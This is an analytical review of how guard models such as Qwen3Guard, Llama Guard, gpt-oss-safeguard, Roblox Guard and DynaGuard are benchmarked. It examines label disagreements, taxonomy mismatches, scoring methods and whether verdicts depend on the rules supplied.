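The columns differ only in how the software treats one label, yet switching from strict to loose mode raises F1 by 14 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 15 on Aegis 1.0. Qwen Team attributes this to the policies behind the datasets. Loose mode misses many borderline prompts when annotators marked most of them unsafe, as Qwen Team believes they did for Aegis. Strict mode produces false alarms when annotators accepted such prompts, so no single setting can match both sets of labels.

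Qwen Team suggests that the datasets differ on whether a prompt check should block a borderline prompt or let it through and trust the chatbot to answer safely. This would explain why the choice between strict and loose mode usually matters less for responses, since there is no later step to rely on. On BeaverTails, for example, the same model has an F1 of 86.6 in strict mode and 85.5 in loose mode.

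Policy is probably only part of the explanation, because false alarms reduce F1 more when unsafe items are rare. For example, a hypothetical model might catch 75% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones in loose mode, and catch 90% and wrongly flag 8% in strict mode, with the same rates on every dataset. If 7% of prompts are unsafe, as in ToxicChat, its F1 is 0.74 in loose mode and 0.61 in strict mode. If 68% are unsafe, as in Aegis 1.0, its F1 is 0.85 in loose mode and 0.93 in strict mode. The better mode therefore depends on the share of unsafe prompts, even when the definition of harm stays the same.

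The OpenAI set is stronger evidence of a real disagreement about what is harmful. A loose-mode F1 of 81.3 requires a recall of at least 68%, even with no false positives. Strict mode catches everything that loose mode does, so its recall is at least as high. With that recall and 31% of prompts unsafe, strict mode must have flagged at least 14% of the prompts labelled safe for its F1 to be as low as 68.8. The same kind of calculation for ToxicChat gives at most 7%. The rarity of unsafe prompts can't explain this difference in false positive rates, though ToxicChat may have more plainly harmless requests, which would lower its rate.

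The same disagreement can change which model ranks higher. ShieldGemma 9B beats WildGuard 82.1 to 72.1 on the OpenAI set, but WildGuard beats ShieldGemma 89.4 to 70.3 on Aegis 1.0. An evaluation that used only one of these datasets would miss this reversal.

It also affects Qwen3Guard's headline result. Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for the 8B model across seven sets of English prompts, against 87.0 for its closest competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. But that average uses whichever mode, strict or loose, scored higher on each dataset. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, both slightly below PolyGuard. An operator can choose a mode to suit its policy, but would have to choose before seeing which one scored better. The lead on responses is more secure, since strict mode alone averages 83.6, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard, the best of the other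 models.

Having three labels seems to help a model cover different policies. Qwen Team trained a 4B version with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Its single boundary had to fall somewhere between the two datasets' definitions of unsafe, and it scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis 1.0. A version with a third label scored 80.9 on ToxicChat in loose mode and 90.9 on Aegis 1.0 in strict mode.

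The third label, "controversial", only marks items near the boundary of one policy. To create it, Qwen Team divided its training data in half and trained a stricter and a looser model on each half by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the other half, and items on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". The label therefore doesn't distinguish what a fiction site would allow from what a pharmacy would allow. The site in the earlier example would want to be loose about sex between adults and perhaps strict about self-harm, but the switch applies to every category at once.

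Wang and Li (2025) make this criticism in *OpenGuardrails*, which presents a competing product that lets the operator select the categories to enforce and set a threshold. They are right that one switch is a crude control. However, Sadhu and colleagues extracted scores from Qwen3Guard and greatly improved its results by resetting the threshold, so Wang and Li are wrong in practice to argue that the model offers no score to compare with a threshold because it writes its verdict as structured text.

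An in-house test by Qwen Team is an extreme case of a dataset built around one developer's rules. Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for politically sensitive topics, which covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. The team wrote a Chinese test for this category with 1,412 prompts, 862 of them harmful. Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode has an F1 of 88.6 on the test, while Llama Guard 3 has 19.8 and WildGuard has 17.8. A program that flagged every prompt would score 76. The two lower scores may reflect differences in policy rather than poor classification. Llama Guard 3's taxonomy, for example, covers defamation and elections but has no general category for political falsehoods.

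Translating a dataset can also carry its definition of harm into another culture. Qwen Team machine-translated ToxicChat, WildGuardTest, XSTest and BeaverTails for its other Chinese tests. A Chinese score on ToxicChat therefore measures both the model's ability to read Chinese and its agreement with four researchers in San Diego about what is toxic in English.

### What happened when auditors changed the labels

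When a guard model disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. Suleymanov and colleagues examined this possibility with CourtGuard, their system that looks up policy passages and has language models argue over them. They first tested it on 1,785 items from eight datasets, including 270 from ToxicChat and 150 from BeaverTails. Human auditors then reviewed items where CourtGuard's verdict differed from the label, judging them by policies from MLCommons and OpenAI. A label was changed only if three auditors all agreed with CourtGuard.

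The auditors changed 14.44% of the ToxicChat labels and 14.67% of the BeaverTails labels, or 39 and 22 items. Suleymanov and colleagues do not report how many disagreements the auditors reviewed or how many labels they changed in total. In the published results, however, one version of CourtGuard had 1,523 correct verdicts before the audit and 1,619 after it. Each changed label can make at most one more verdict correct, so the auditors must have changed at least 96 labels, or about 5% of all labels.

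Suleymanov and colleagues attribute CourtGuard's disagreements with ToxicChat's labels more to mismatched aims than to annotator error. The labels describe the user's prompt, but CourtGuard judges the chatbot's response. Several conversations had no response, and the researchers counted these as safe because an empty reply can't help anyone do harm. They also counted conversations as safe when the chatbot refused a jailbreak attempt. Other disagreements involved erotica, on which the policies set different limits. The explanation is convincing, because the annotators labelled the prompts as they meant to and the mistake was to use those labels to grade verdicts on responses.

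Suleymanov and colleagues' explanation for BeaverTails is weaker. They attribute most of the changes to its different categories and its labelling of questions and answers as pairs. Yet their published examples include a description of the foxglove plant and statistics about taxi drivers, both originally labelled unsafe. The foxglove answer usefully warns that the plant can be toxic. Annotator error seems to explain these two examples better, and the researchers say that sensitive topics can trigger unsafe labels on harmless requests. They don't count the changes by cause, so their view that mismatch matters more than error is a judgment about the cases they read.

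Some of the new labels are also open to dispute. In one item, a user asks how to find chop shops (places that dismantle stolen cars) in Los Angeles. The response suggests contacting the police and the motor vehicle department and asking at junkyards. The auditors changed the label from safe to unsafe because the answer could help someone find a chop shop. Others might consider the response fairly safe because it refers the user to the police.

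CourtGuard's developers benefit if the labels are wrong, and the way they chose items for review favoured their system. The auditors reviewed only items where CourtGuard disagreed with the label, so changing a label could only increase CourtGuard's number of correct verdicts. The auditors also saw CourtGuard's reasoning, which may have influenced them. The table compares the number of correct verdicts before and after the audit.

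| System | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard with gpt-oss-20b, one round of debate | 1,523 | 1,619 | 96 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1,447 | 1,523 | 76 |
| WildGuard | 1,499 | 1,569 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1,348 | 1,400 | 52 |

The other systems' scores also rose, which suggests that many of the label changes were reasonable, or at least that several models classify harm much as the auditors do. But CourtGuard's lead over WildGuard grew from 24 items to 50, and some of that growth comes from the audit method. A fairer audit would also recheck a random sample of items on which CourtGuard and the label agreed, and hide CourtGuard's verdicts from the auditors.

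### Scoring a model when the categories don't match

Even when the labels are reliable, a dataset and a guard model rarely have the same categories. When OpenAI's researchers compared moderation services in 2023, they paired categories by hand where they could, but some had no match. Perspective, for instance, has no self-harm category. Inan and colleagues used other methods, partly because even matching categories can have different rules.

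For an overall safe or unsafe verdict from a service with several categories, they took the maximum over categories:

```
hate 0.08, sexual 0.11, violence 0.62
unsafe score = max(0.08, 0.11, 0.62) = 0.62
```

This method ignores whether the service chose the right category. A request for an illegal gun counts as caught even if the service flagged it only as violence. That is reasonable for an operator who just wants to block the message. But the score also counts flags in categories that the dataset's policy doesn't cover. If a dataset has no rule against erotica, a service with a sexual category may flag a love scene, and that flag is scored as a false alarm.

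When Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard on a single category, they counted harmful items from other categories as negatives, a method called one-versus-all. For the commercial services, they left those items out when the taxonomies differed, which is called one-versus-benign.

The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a dataset has 20 weapons requests, 80 other harmful requests and 100 safe ones, and a service flags 16 of the weapons requests, 30 of the other harmful ones and 5 of the safe ones.

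| Method | Items counted as false alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-all | 30 + 5 = 35 | 16/51 = 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| One-versus-benign | 5 | 16/21 = 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Inan and colleagues acknowledge that one-versus-benign scoring can give optimistic results. In their comparison, this bias helped only the competing services, so it can't explain Llama Guard's lead on Meta's own test set. On weapons prompts in that set, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.798 and OpenAI's service had 0.035. The more likely reason is that OpenAI's service had no weapons category, while Meta had trained Llama Guard on one.

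One-versus-all scoring can penalize a model unfairly when its taxonomy differs from the dataset's. OpenAI's taxonomy separates hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, but Llama Guard's puts them all in one category. In a test for hate alone, Llama Guard may flag a violent prompt that contains no hate, and this counts as a false alarm even though the prompt is unsafe. Inan and colleagues give this as one reason Llama Guard's scores for single categories on the OpenAI set are lower than its overall score.

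## How well does a guard model apply a taxonomy it was not trained on?

A guard model given a new taxonomy should classify by that taxonomy, not the one it was trained on. A good score on another organisation's dataset doesn't prove that it does, because most content gets the same label under different policies. For example, a death threat breaks the rules of Meta, OpenAI and Roblox. If 95 out of 100 items get the same label under two policies, a model that applies the old policy perfectly will still score 95% on the new one.

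The most direct test is to run the same model with and without the new rules and score both runs against labels that follow those rules. Few researchers have done this. Some supply the rules but skip the run without them, so their results don't show how much the rules contributed. Others never supply the rules, so their results show only how much of the new policy the model's built-in taxonomy already covers.

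### Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories

Inan and colleagues made a direct comparison in 2023 on the OpenAI moderation set. They measured AUPRC, which is higher when a model ranks unsafe items above safe ones.

| Model and input | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with Meta's own categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories, briefly described | 0.847 |
| The same, plus two to four examples per category | 0.872 |
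| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 |

Llama Guard scored well without OpenAI's categories, at 0.837 compared with about 0.31 for a random ranking. Adding the categories raised its score by only 0.010. The set has about 520 unsafe prompts, which gives each score a 95% margin of very roughly 0.03. Inan and colleagues give no interval for the difference between the two runs, so the gain could be due to chance.

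Adding examples had a larger effect. It brought the total gain to 0.035 and put Llama Guard ahead of OpenAI's service, which OpenAI had trained on similar data. This may be because examples show how the annotators labelled borderline cases, which a short description leaves out. An operator would need at most a few dozen labelled examples. However, Inan and colleagues report only one few-shot score, and different examples might have changed it.

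On ToxicChat, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.626, compared with 0.588 for OpenAI's service and 0.532 for Perspective. None of the three had trained on ToxicChat, so the result shows that Llama Guard classified an unfamiliar kind of prompt better than the older services did. Inan and colleagues put a brief description of ToxicChat's taxonomy in Llama Guard's input but report no run without it, so the result doesn't show whether the description helped.

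Llama Guard scored lower on the OpenAI set when it had to identify the right category as well as recognise that a prompt was unsafe. Meta's taxonomy had no specific guidance on sexual content involving minors, harassment or graphic violence, which are all separate categories in OpenAI's. Few-shot examples reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Category errors matter to an operator who responds differently to each category, for instance by showing a helpline after a message about self-harm and suspending the account after harassment.

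Inan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard and the ordinary Llama 2 7B on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data. With 20% of the data, Llama Guard did about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it. If they used the standard split, 20% is about 1,000 prompts, of which some 70 are toxic. An operator with that many labels could therefore save a good deal of work by starting from a guard model. But the experiment measures how fast a model learns from new labels, so it doesn't show how well a model follows new written rules.

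Llama Guard has been tested on OpenAI's categories and ToxicChat, but these two outside taxonomies overlap heavily with Meta's, so the results are narrow evidence that it can adapt to others. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) overlooks these tests when it describes the Llama Guard family as trained and evaluated within a single policy space. The paper proposes a broader test for images, in which a model is trained on one policy and tested on others it has not seen. Its five policies differ in the number and detail of their categories.

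### A check against Perspective

*Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Luong, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers collected prompts that had drawn toxic replies in real conversations and used them to test several chatbots. They scored the chatbots' responses with Perspective and wanted to use Llama Guard as a second measure.

The researchers tested Llama Guard on 210 extreme responses, each with a Perspective score above 0.9 for at least one of toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Llama Guard flagged 49 of them (23%) with its default taxonomy and 68 (32%) with Perspective's definitions instead.

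Meta's 2023 taxonomy has no general rule against swearing or insults, which partly explains the first number. For the second number, the input included the relevant definitions, so the missing rule can't explain why Llama Guard still classified 142 of the responses as safe.

Perspective's scores are not human labels, however, so some of the 210 responses may have been harmless. One prompt in the dataset asks for a sonnet in which a man calls his older brother "Stupid". A poem like that could get a high score for insult, but few people would consider it unsafe. Luong and colleagues reviewed Llama Guard's results by hand and found them questionable, but did not report how many were wrong. They also asked Llama Guard's developers whether the set-up was correct, so it may have contained a mistake.

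The sample also contained no responses that Perspective rated as harmless, so the rise from 49 to 68 could mean that Llama Guard applied the new definitions to some extent, or that the new text made it flag more responses of every kind.

### gpt-oss-safeguard with OpenAI's policies

OpenAI supplied written policies in all three of its classification tests of gpt-oss-safeguard. The table shows F1 on the two public datasets and, in the last column, the share of items that a model labelled correctly under all of several policies at once.

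| Model | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat | Several policies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 75.9% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |

These F1 scores are well above those of the first Llama Guard, which *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured at 75.8% on the OpenAI set and 61.6% on ToxicChat. That measurement used only the human-labelled part of ToxicChat's test set, which tends to raise F1, so the real improvement on ToxicChat may be larger than it looks. Most of the improvement probably comes from better general-purpose models, because gpt-oss-20b, which lacks the special training, does nearly as well as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

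The test with several policies is much stricter than F1 on a public dataset. One wrong label fails the whole item, so a model that is right about most policies can still get a low score. The model also has to identify the right policy. If a message breaks the harassment policy but not the violence policy, and the model flags it under both, the result is an error in OpenAI's test, though it would be correct in a test of only whether the message is unsafe.

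The special training raised the score on this test by 11 to 14 percentage points, compared with 2 to 4 points of F1 on the public datasets. This may be because reasonable policies would agree on most items in the public datasets, although the stricter measure used in this test also magnifies small differences. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, these scores would mean that gpt-oss-120b was right about 89% of the time on each policy and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b about 93%.

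OpenAI wrote every policy used in these tests. For the moderation set, it used its internal safety policies and adapted one to reflect later changes. For ToxicChat, it wrote a short prompt based on some of those policies instead of using the definition the annotators had followed. OpenAI doesn't report whether the model had seen the same policies in training, or how it scores when the input contains no policy. The results show that the model can apply OpenAI's rules well, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would apply rules written by a hospital or a games company.

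### Roblox Guard and a taxonomy that was not really new

Nandwana and colleagues designed Roblox Guard 1.0 to work with taxonomies it had not seen. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 384,000 examples and kept each source dataset's categories and definitions instead of converting them all to one list. Many of the examples include written reasoning, and the researchers varied the order of the reasoning, verdict and category so that the model would not depend on one format.

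Roblox Guard received a taxonomy with every test item, but Nandwana and colleagues don't make clear whether the six models they compared it with did too. Its results were mixed on datasets from outside its training. It had the highest F1 of the seven models on ToxicChat, at 79.1%, but the lowest on the OpenAI moderation set, at 70.3%, where Llama Guard 3 scored 79.4% and ShieldGemma 82.1%.

Roblox Guard also had the highest score on SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot responses that Nandwana and colleagues count as outside its training. But SafeRLHF is a weak test of adaptation because Roblox Guard was trained on BeaverTails, and Choi and colleagues point out that the two datasets share a pool of prompts.

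The researchers also built RobloxGuard-Eval, a test set based on Roblox's own rules. Policy experts labelled 2,872 exchanges and found violations in 892 of them. The test set covers 22 of the 25 categories in Roblox's taxonomy. The paper says 23 because it counts "None" as a category.

| Model | F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval |
|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5% |
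| A program that flags everything | 47.4% |
| BingoGuard | 25.9% |
| NemoGuard | 23.6% |
| Roblox Guard without synthetic training data | 20.3% |
| WildGuard | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5% |

Nandwana and colleagues generated about 174,000 of Roblox Guard's training examples from a document containing Roblox's categories and their definitions, so the model had in effect been trained on this taxonomy before the test. This makes it hard to accept their claim that the 79.6% is a sign of adaptability without any task-specific tuning.

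The version without those examples is a better test of adaptation. It was trained on three public datasets, each with its own taxonomy, and then tested on Roblox's. Its F1 of 20.3% implies that it missed at least roughly 85% of the violations, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones. It also failed to produce valid output on another benchmark, HarmBench, so formatting problems may explain some of the drop. Even so, the result suggests that training on a few taxonomies does not teach an 8-billion-parameter model to apply whatever taxonomy an operator might write.

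With no special training on Roblox's rules, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 85.6% against experts' labels in a separate check of automatic labelling, far above its 66.3% in the main comparison. The labelling instructions included an overview of Roblox's standards, so GPT-4o may have scored lower in the main comparison because it did not get the rules there. The items in the two tests may also have differed in difficulty.

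The overall scores on RobloxGuard-Eval are a poor measure of how well a model applies Roblox's most unusual rules. Eight of the categories have eight examples or fewer, and together they make up 33 of the 892 violations. Soliciting donations has five examples and paid random items has two, so a model could get all seven wrong and lose less than one percentage point of recall. The rule against directing users off the platform is better covered, with 67 examples.

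### Specialised rules that nobody supplied

Poly-Guard tests guard models on a much wider range of rules. It appears to be the benchmark Li and colleagues call GuardSet-X in their tests of LPG. Kang and colleagues used an automated agent to collect more than 150 policy documents in eight areas, including finance, law, education and social media. Language models turned them into over 1,000 rules. Other models, with few safety restrictions, then wrote messages that break the rules, and small edits to each message produced a harmless counterpart.

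Kang and colleagues ran all 19 guard models with their default settings, so the models did not receive the rules. The table shows F1 for four of the models in four areas. For comparison, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67%.

| Model | Messaging platforms | EU data protection law | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1% | 6.0% | 58.5% | 83.5% |
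| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.7% | 7.2% | 1.9% | 51.3% |
| WildGuard | 76.0% | 66.4% | 86.5% | 80.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1% | 78.2% | 90.4% | 85.0% |

The low scores measure gaps between a model's built-in taxonomy and the test's rules. Llama Guard 4's 6.0% on data protection law, for instance, doesn't show that it would fail if an operator wrote the relevant rules into its input. The high scores also need careful interpretation, because many of the finance items involve fraud, forged documents or money laundering, which general taxonomies already forbid. A model can catch these without being given any financial rules.

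Scores can differ just as much within one platform's policy. For Instagram's rules, Kang and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. (The paper's per-model scores for hate speech average 0.64 across all 19 models and 0.71 without the two that flagged almost nothing, so the published averages may exclude some models.) Nearly every safety taxonomy includes hate speech, while identity misrepresentation is mainly a concern for social networks.

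Later versions of Llama Guard cover more of Instagram's rules. The average F1 over 23 categories rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4. The misinformation score rose from 0.045 to 0.692, while the hate speech score fell from 0.769 to 0.734. The models again ran on their default taxonomies, so the improvement came from Meta's changes to the models, not from anything an operator wrote.

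Across the social media tests, average precision was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to a conservative bias, meaning that guard models avoid false alarms by letting more violations through. Missing rules could be a simpler explanation for much of the difference, because a model whose taxonomy has no rule about fake identities is correct under that taxonomy when it doesn't flag them.

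### When the model lacks the knowledge

Sometimes the difficulty is in the content rather than the rule. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one makes the asset look safer than it is. A model that applies the everyday meaning of "haircut" will classify the request as harmless.

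ExpGuard is a guard model trained on the vocabulary of finance, medicine and law. Its developers gathered 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful prompts about them, and had three language models label the results. They set aside 2,275 items for testing. On the test prompts, ExpGuard had an F1 of 93.3%, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard and 71.1% for Llama Guard 3.

This tested what a model learns in training, not how well it adapts to a new taxonomy. ExpGuard's input always lists the same 13 general categories, such as privacy violation and fraud, with no detailed rules for banks, hospitals or law firms. Choi and colleagues don't report giving such rules to the other models either.

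The specialised training data clearly helped with prompts. Without it, ExpGuard's F1 on prompts fell to 85.3%, close to WildGuard's score. Its F1 on responses fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%, which is less than the variation between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Most of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on responses, 92.7% to 77.4%, must therefore have another cause, perhaps its larger collection of general training data.

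ExpGuard also had an advantage in this test because the test items came from the same process as its specialised training data. Experts checked only the finance labels. The experts were three of the paper's authors, all bank employees, and they could see the language models' label while choosing theirs, which makes agreement more likely.

A written policy can fill some gaps in a guard model's knowledge, for instance by defining the financial term "haircut" next to the rule against misleading investors. But the operator would have to anticipate each term, and Choi and colleagues list 989 for finance alone. Defining them all would take far more than the 400 to 600 tokens that OpenAI found to work best for a policy. A strong general-purpose model would probably know most of the terms already, but the comparison did not include one.

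## Does the verdict depend on the rules supplied?

A guard model can score well on a test that supplies rules without using those rules. In the regulatory test by Sadhu and colleagues, each item pairs a rule with an account of what a firm did. LPG, the guard model that replaces most of its written reasoning with internal steps, had an AUROC of 0.943 on these cases. A bag-of-words model, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order, scored 0.931 without seeing any rules, though it had the advantage of learning from labelled cases in the same areas of regulation. The account alone is therefore enough to predict most of the labels, even though the researchers had removed the field that stated the outcome, such as a fine.

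This also explains why Qwen3Guard improved so much on the same cases when the researchers reset its threshold. Qwen3Guard never received the rules, so its scores must reflect how much a case sounds like a violation. To find out whether the rules matter, a tester has to keep the case the same and change the rules.

### One case under five policies

Suppose a firm kept customers' personal data for 400 days. Its policy has three rules: delete customer data within 90 days, encrypt all laptops, and report any data breach within 72 hours. The table compares the correct verdict with the verdict of a model that reacts only to the words "kept for 400 days".

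| Change to the policy | Correct verdict | Model that ignores the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Delete all three rules | Safe | Unsafe |
| Delete only the 90-day rule | Safe | Unsafe |
| Move the 90-day rule to the end | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Replace it with "The firm may keep customer data for up to 500 days" | Safe | Unsafe |

An ordinary test contains only the first row, where both columns agree. A model can pass the second row by answering "safe" whenever the list is empty, and the third by checking whether any rule mentions keeping data. A model that ignores the rules will always pass the reordering test, so that test is useful only alongside the others. The last row is the hardest to pass because the rule about keeping data is still there, at the same position in the list, and only its content has changed.

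### Removing the violated rule

Li and colleagues ran deletion and reordering tests in May 2026 to show why a model like LPG was needed. They tested DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply custom policies, and the general-purpose Qwen3-4B with and without written reasoning.

With the whole policy removed, all three models answered "safe" almost every time, and F1 fell below 6%, so their verdicts did depend on having a policy. The next test removed only the rules that each item violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict.

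| Model | F1 with the full policy | Verdicts that correctly changed to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 55.1% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | 36% |

In the 400-day data case, DynaGuard-8B would usually still report a violation after the operator deleted the 90-day rule and left only the rules on laptops and breaches.

The paper doesn't name the dataset for this test or say how many items it had. The F1 scores match those on an altered version of DynaBench, a benchmark of custom policies with 543 test items. If the test used that dataset, the published accuracy and F1 imply that Qwen3-4B detected about 37 violations without reasoning and 117 with it, while DynaGuard-8B detected about 100. The percentages in the last column are probably shares of these detected violations. The 64% would then have a margin of error of about 15 percentage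 points and the 36% a margin of about 9, so the gap between them is still unlikely to be due to chance.

Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that training on policies had eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. They compared DynaGuard-8B, which started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A fair test of erosion would compare the same model before and after training.

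The reordering test used 2,000 random items from GuardSet-X and compared the original order of the rules with reversed and random orders. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell 7.4 points, from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B lost 2.8 points without reasoning and gained 0.4 with it. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard model that writes out its reasoning, gained 6.4 points. DynaGuard kept more of its verdicts than Qwen3-4B (87% compared with 80%), but the verdicts it changed mostly went from right to wrong.

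These researchers were testing competitors of their own system, LPG, and they don't report the same deletion test for it. They did test LPG on the altered DynaBench, where they had shuffled the rules for half of the items and removed the violated rules from 30% of the violating items. LPG's accuracy fell 1.7 points from the original version, while DynaGuard-4B's fell 12.3 points. But the larger DynaGuard-8B did almost as well as LPG on the altered version.

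### What DynaGuard's own results add

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Maryland and Capital One, presents both a guard model and DynaBench, the benchmark used to test it. None of the rules in the test set appear in the training data, and some of the policies allow content that a safety filter would usually flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. DynaGuard-8B had an F1 of 73.1% on the test set, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3.

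One experiment suggests that DynaGuard does use the rules it receives. Ministral-8B, a small general-purpose model, answered prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things such as length and format. A guard model checked each answer against the instructions, and if it found a violation, Ministral-8B tried again after receiving the guard model's explanation. DynaGuard's feedback raised the share of correct answers from 57.3% to 63.8%, while feedback from three other guard models left it the same or slightly lower. Because instructions about format have nothing to do with harm, a general sense of what sounds like a violation would not have helped much. The gain doesn't measure how often DynaGuard's individual verdicts were right.

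The F1 scores on DynaBench are weaker evidence that verdicts depend on the rules supplied, because a model can score well there without seeing the rules. Sadhu and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model on part of the DynaBench test set and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every item had been tested. The model saw the conversations but not the policies, and it reached an AUROC of 0.982 and an F1 of 0.88.

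This result is probably due to how Hoover and colleagues built the test set. They wrote a policy, then created conversations that break it and conversations that follow it, so the label changes with the conversation while the policy stays the same. If the violating conversations share certain phrases, a model can learn to recognise those conversations without any rules. To make the rules necessary, the test set would need many conversations that violate one policy but are acceptable under another.

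This shortcut does not explain DynaGuard's own score. When the bag-of-words model was trained on DynaBench's official training set instead, its F1 on the test set was only 0.51 to 0.61, which is close to chance. DynaGuard was also trained on that set, so it must have learned more than word frequencies. But a high score on DynaBench still doesn't show whether a model followed the policy or just recognised a conversation that had gone wrong. LPG had an AUROC of 0.913 on DynaBench with no policy in its input. It scored much lower with the correct policy (0.681) and with an unrelated one (0.687), probably because the long policies pushed parts of the conversation past the 1,024-token limit the researchers had set.

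*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that does vary the policy. It contains records of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Some items share the same record but differ in a permission, threshold or exception in the policy. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy was 80.1% on DynaBench but 64.1% on this dataset, where half of the items are violations. The model wrongly flagged about 45% of the compliant items.

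The drop can't all be due to ignored rules, because Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard on conversations, not records of tool use. The score of GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, also fell, from 83.1% to 76.1%. Feng and colleagues report overall accuracy, so their results don't show how often a verdict changed when only the policy changed.

### Two rules and two scenarios

In August 2026, Sadhu and colleagues named this problem "rule blindness", meaning that a detector's verdict depends on the scenario and not on the rule that governs it. They say that every guard model they tested has this fault.

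That claim combines models that received the rules with models that didn't. The researchers ran Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard with their built-in taxonomies and never showed them the rules, so those results only confirm that a fixed taxonomy doesn't cover data retention or banking law. LPG received the rules through the input its developers provide for custom policies, so its results are the relevant evidence about guard models that accept such policies.

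Many of the deletion tests involved neither group and instead used the researchers' own detector, which reads a language model's internal activations. Its AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule, 0.955 with no rule and 0.955 with a rule from another area of regulation. However, the researchers refitted the detector for each condition, so it could adapt to the missing rule. The test therefore shows that the cases can be judged without the rules, but not how an already trained guard model behaves when an operator deletes a rule.

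To rule out shortcuts, the researchers built a new test set with a crossed design. Each group of four items combines two rules with two scenarios. Here is the data-retention case in that form:

| | Customer data kept for 400 days | Staff data kept for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: delete customer data within 90 days and staff data within 500 | Violation | Allowed |
| Rule B: delete customer data within 500 days and staff data within 90 | Allowed | Violation |

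Each rule appears once with a violation and once without, and so does each scenario. A model that looks only at the scenario gives the same verdict in both rows of a column, so it gets exactly two of the four items right. So does a model that looks only at the rule. To get all four right reliably, a model must identify the type of data, find its limit in the rule and compare that limit with 400.

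The real test set has 200 such groups, or 800 items, from eight areas of regulation and company policy. One group concerns dormant bank accounts with a balance of $2,500, where one limit applies to retail customers and another to institutions. The labels come from comparing numbers, so they don't depend on anyone's judgment. A bag-of-words model had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, which is chance. Random guessing would get all four items right in 6.25% of groups.

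| Model | Received the rule? | AUROC | Groups with all four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | No | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0% to 0.5% |
| LPG | Yes | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one-word verdict | Yes | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, written reasoning | Yes | 0.849 | 74.4% |

The last two rows show the same general-purpose model with the same rules and scenarios. It got no whole group right when it had to answer at once, but about three quarters of them when it could reason step by step first. Written steps probably help because the model can record that the data belongs to customers and that the limit is 90 days, then compare the numbers. For an immediate verdict, it has to do all of this before generating its first token. LPG's ten internal steps were apparently not enough for this task.

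The run with reasoning covered only 40 of the 200 groups, with one prompt, and its 95% interval runs from 59% to 85%. Sadhu and colleagues say it proves that the test is solvable, not that reasoning is necessary. The result agrees with the deletion test by Li and colleagues, where reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's rate of correct changes from 64% to 82%. Both results are encouraging for gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons in writing before it gives a label. But Sadhu and colleagues tested neither that model nor DynaGuard, so their results don't show whether either would pass.

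### The right rule and the wrong verdict

Sadhu and colleagues also ran the deletion, reordering and replacement tests on LPG. For each of 200 violating items from the crossed set, they gave LPG a list containing the violated rule and four irrelevant ones. LPG flagged 182 of the 200. The table shows the results after they changed the list.

| Change to the list | Result | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
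| Remove every rule | 44.5% of verdicts changed to "safe" | 100% |
| Remove only the violated rule | 44.5% changed to "safe" | 100% |
| Replace the violated rule with its permissive counterpart | 7.1% changed to "safe" | 100% |
| Reorder the rules | 92.5% stayed the same | 100% |
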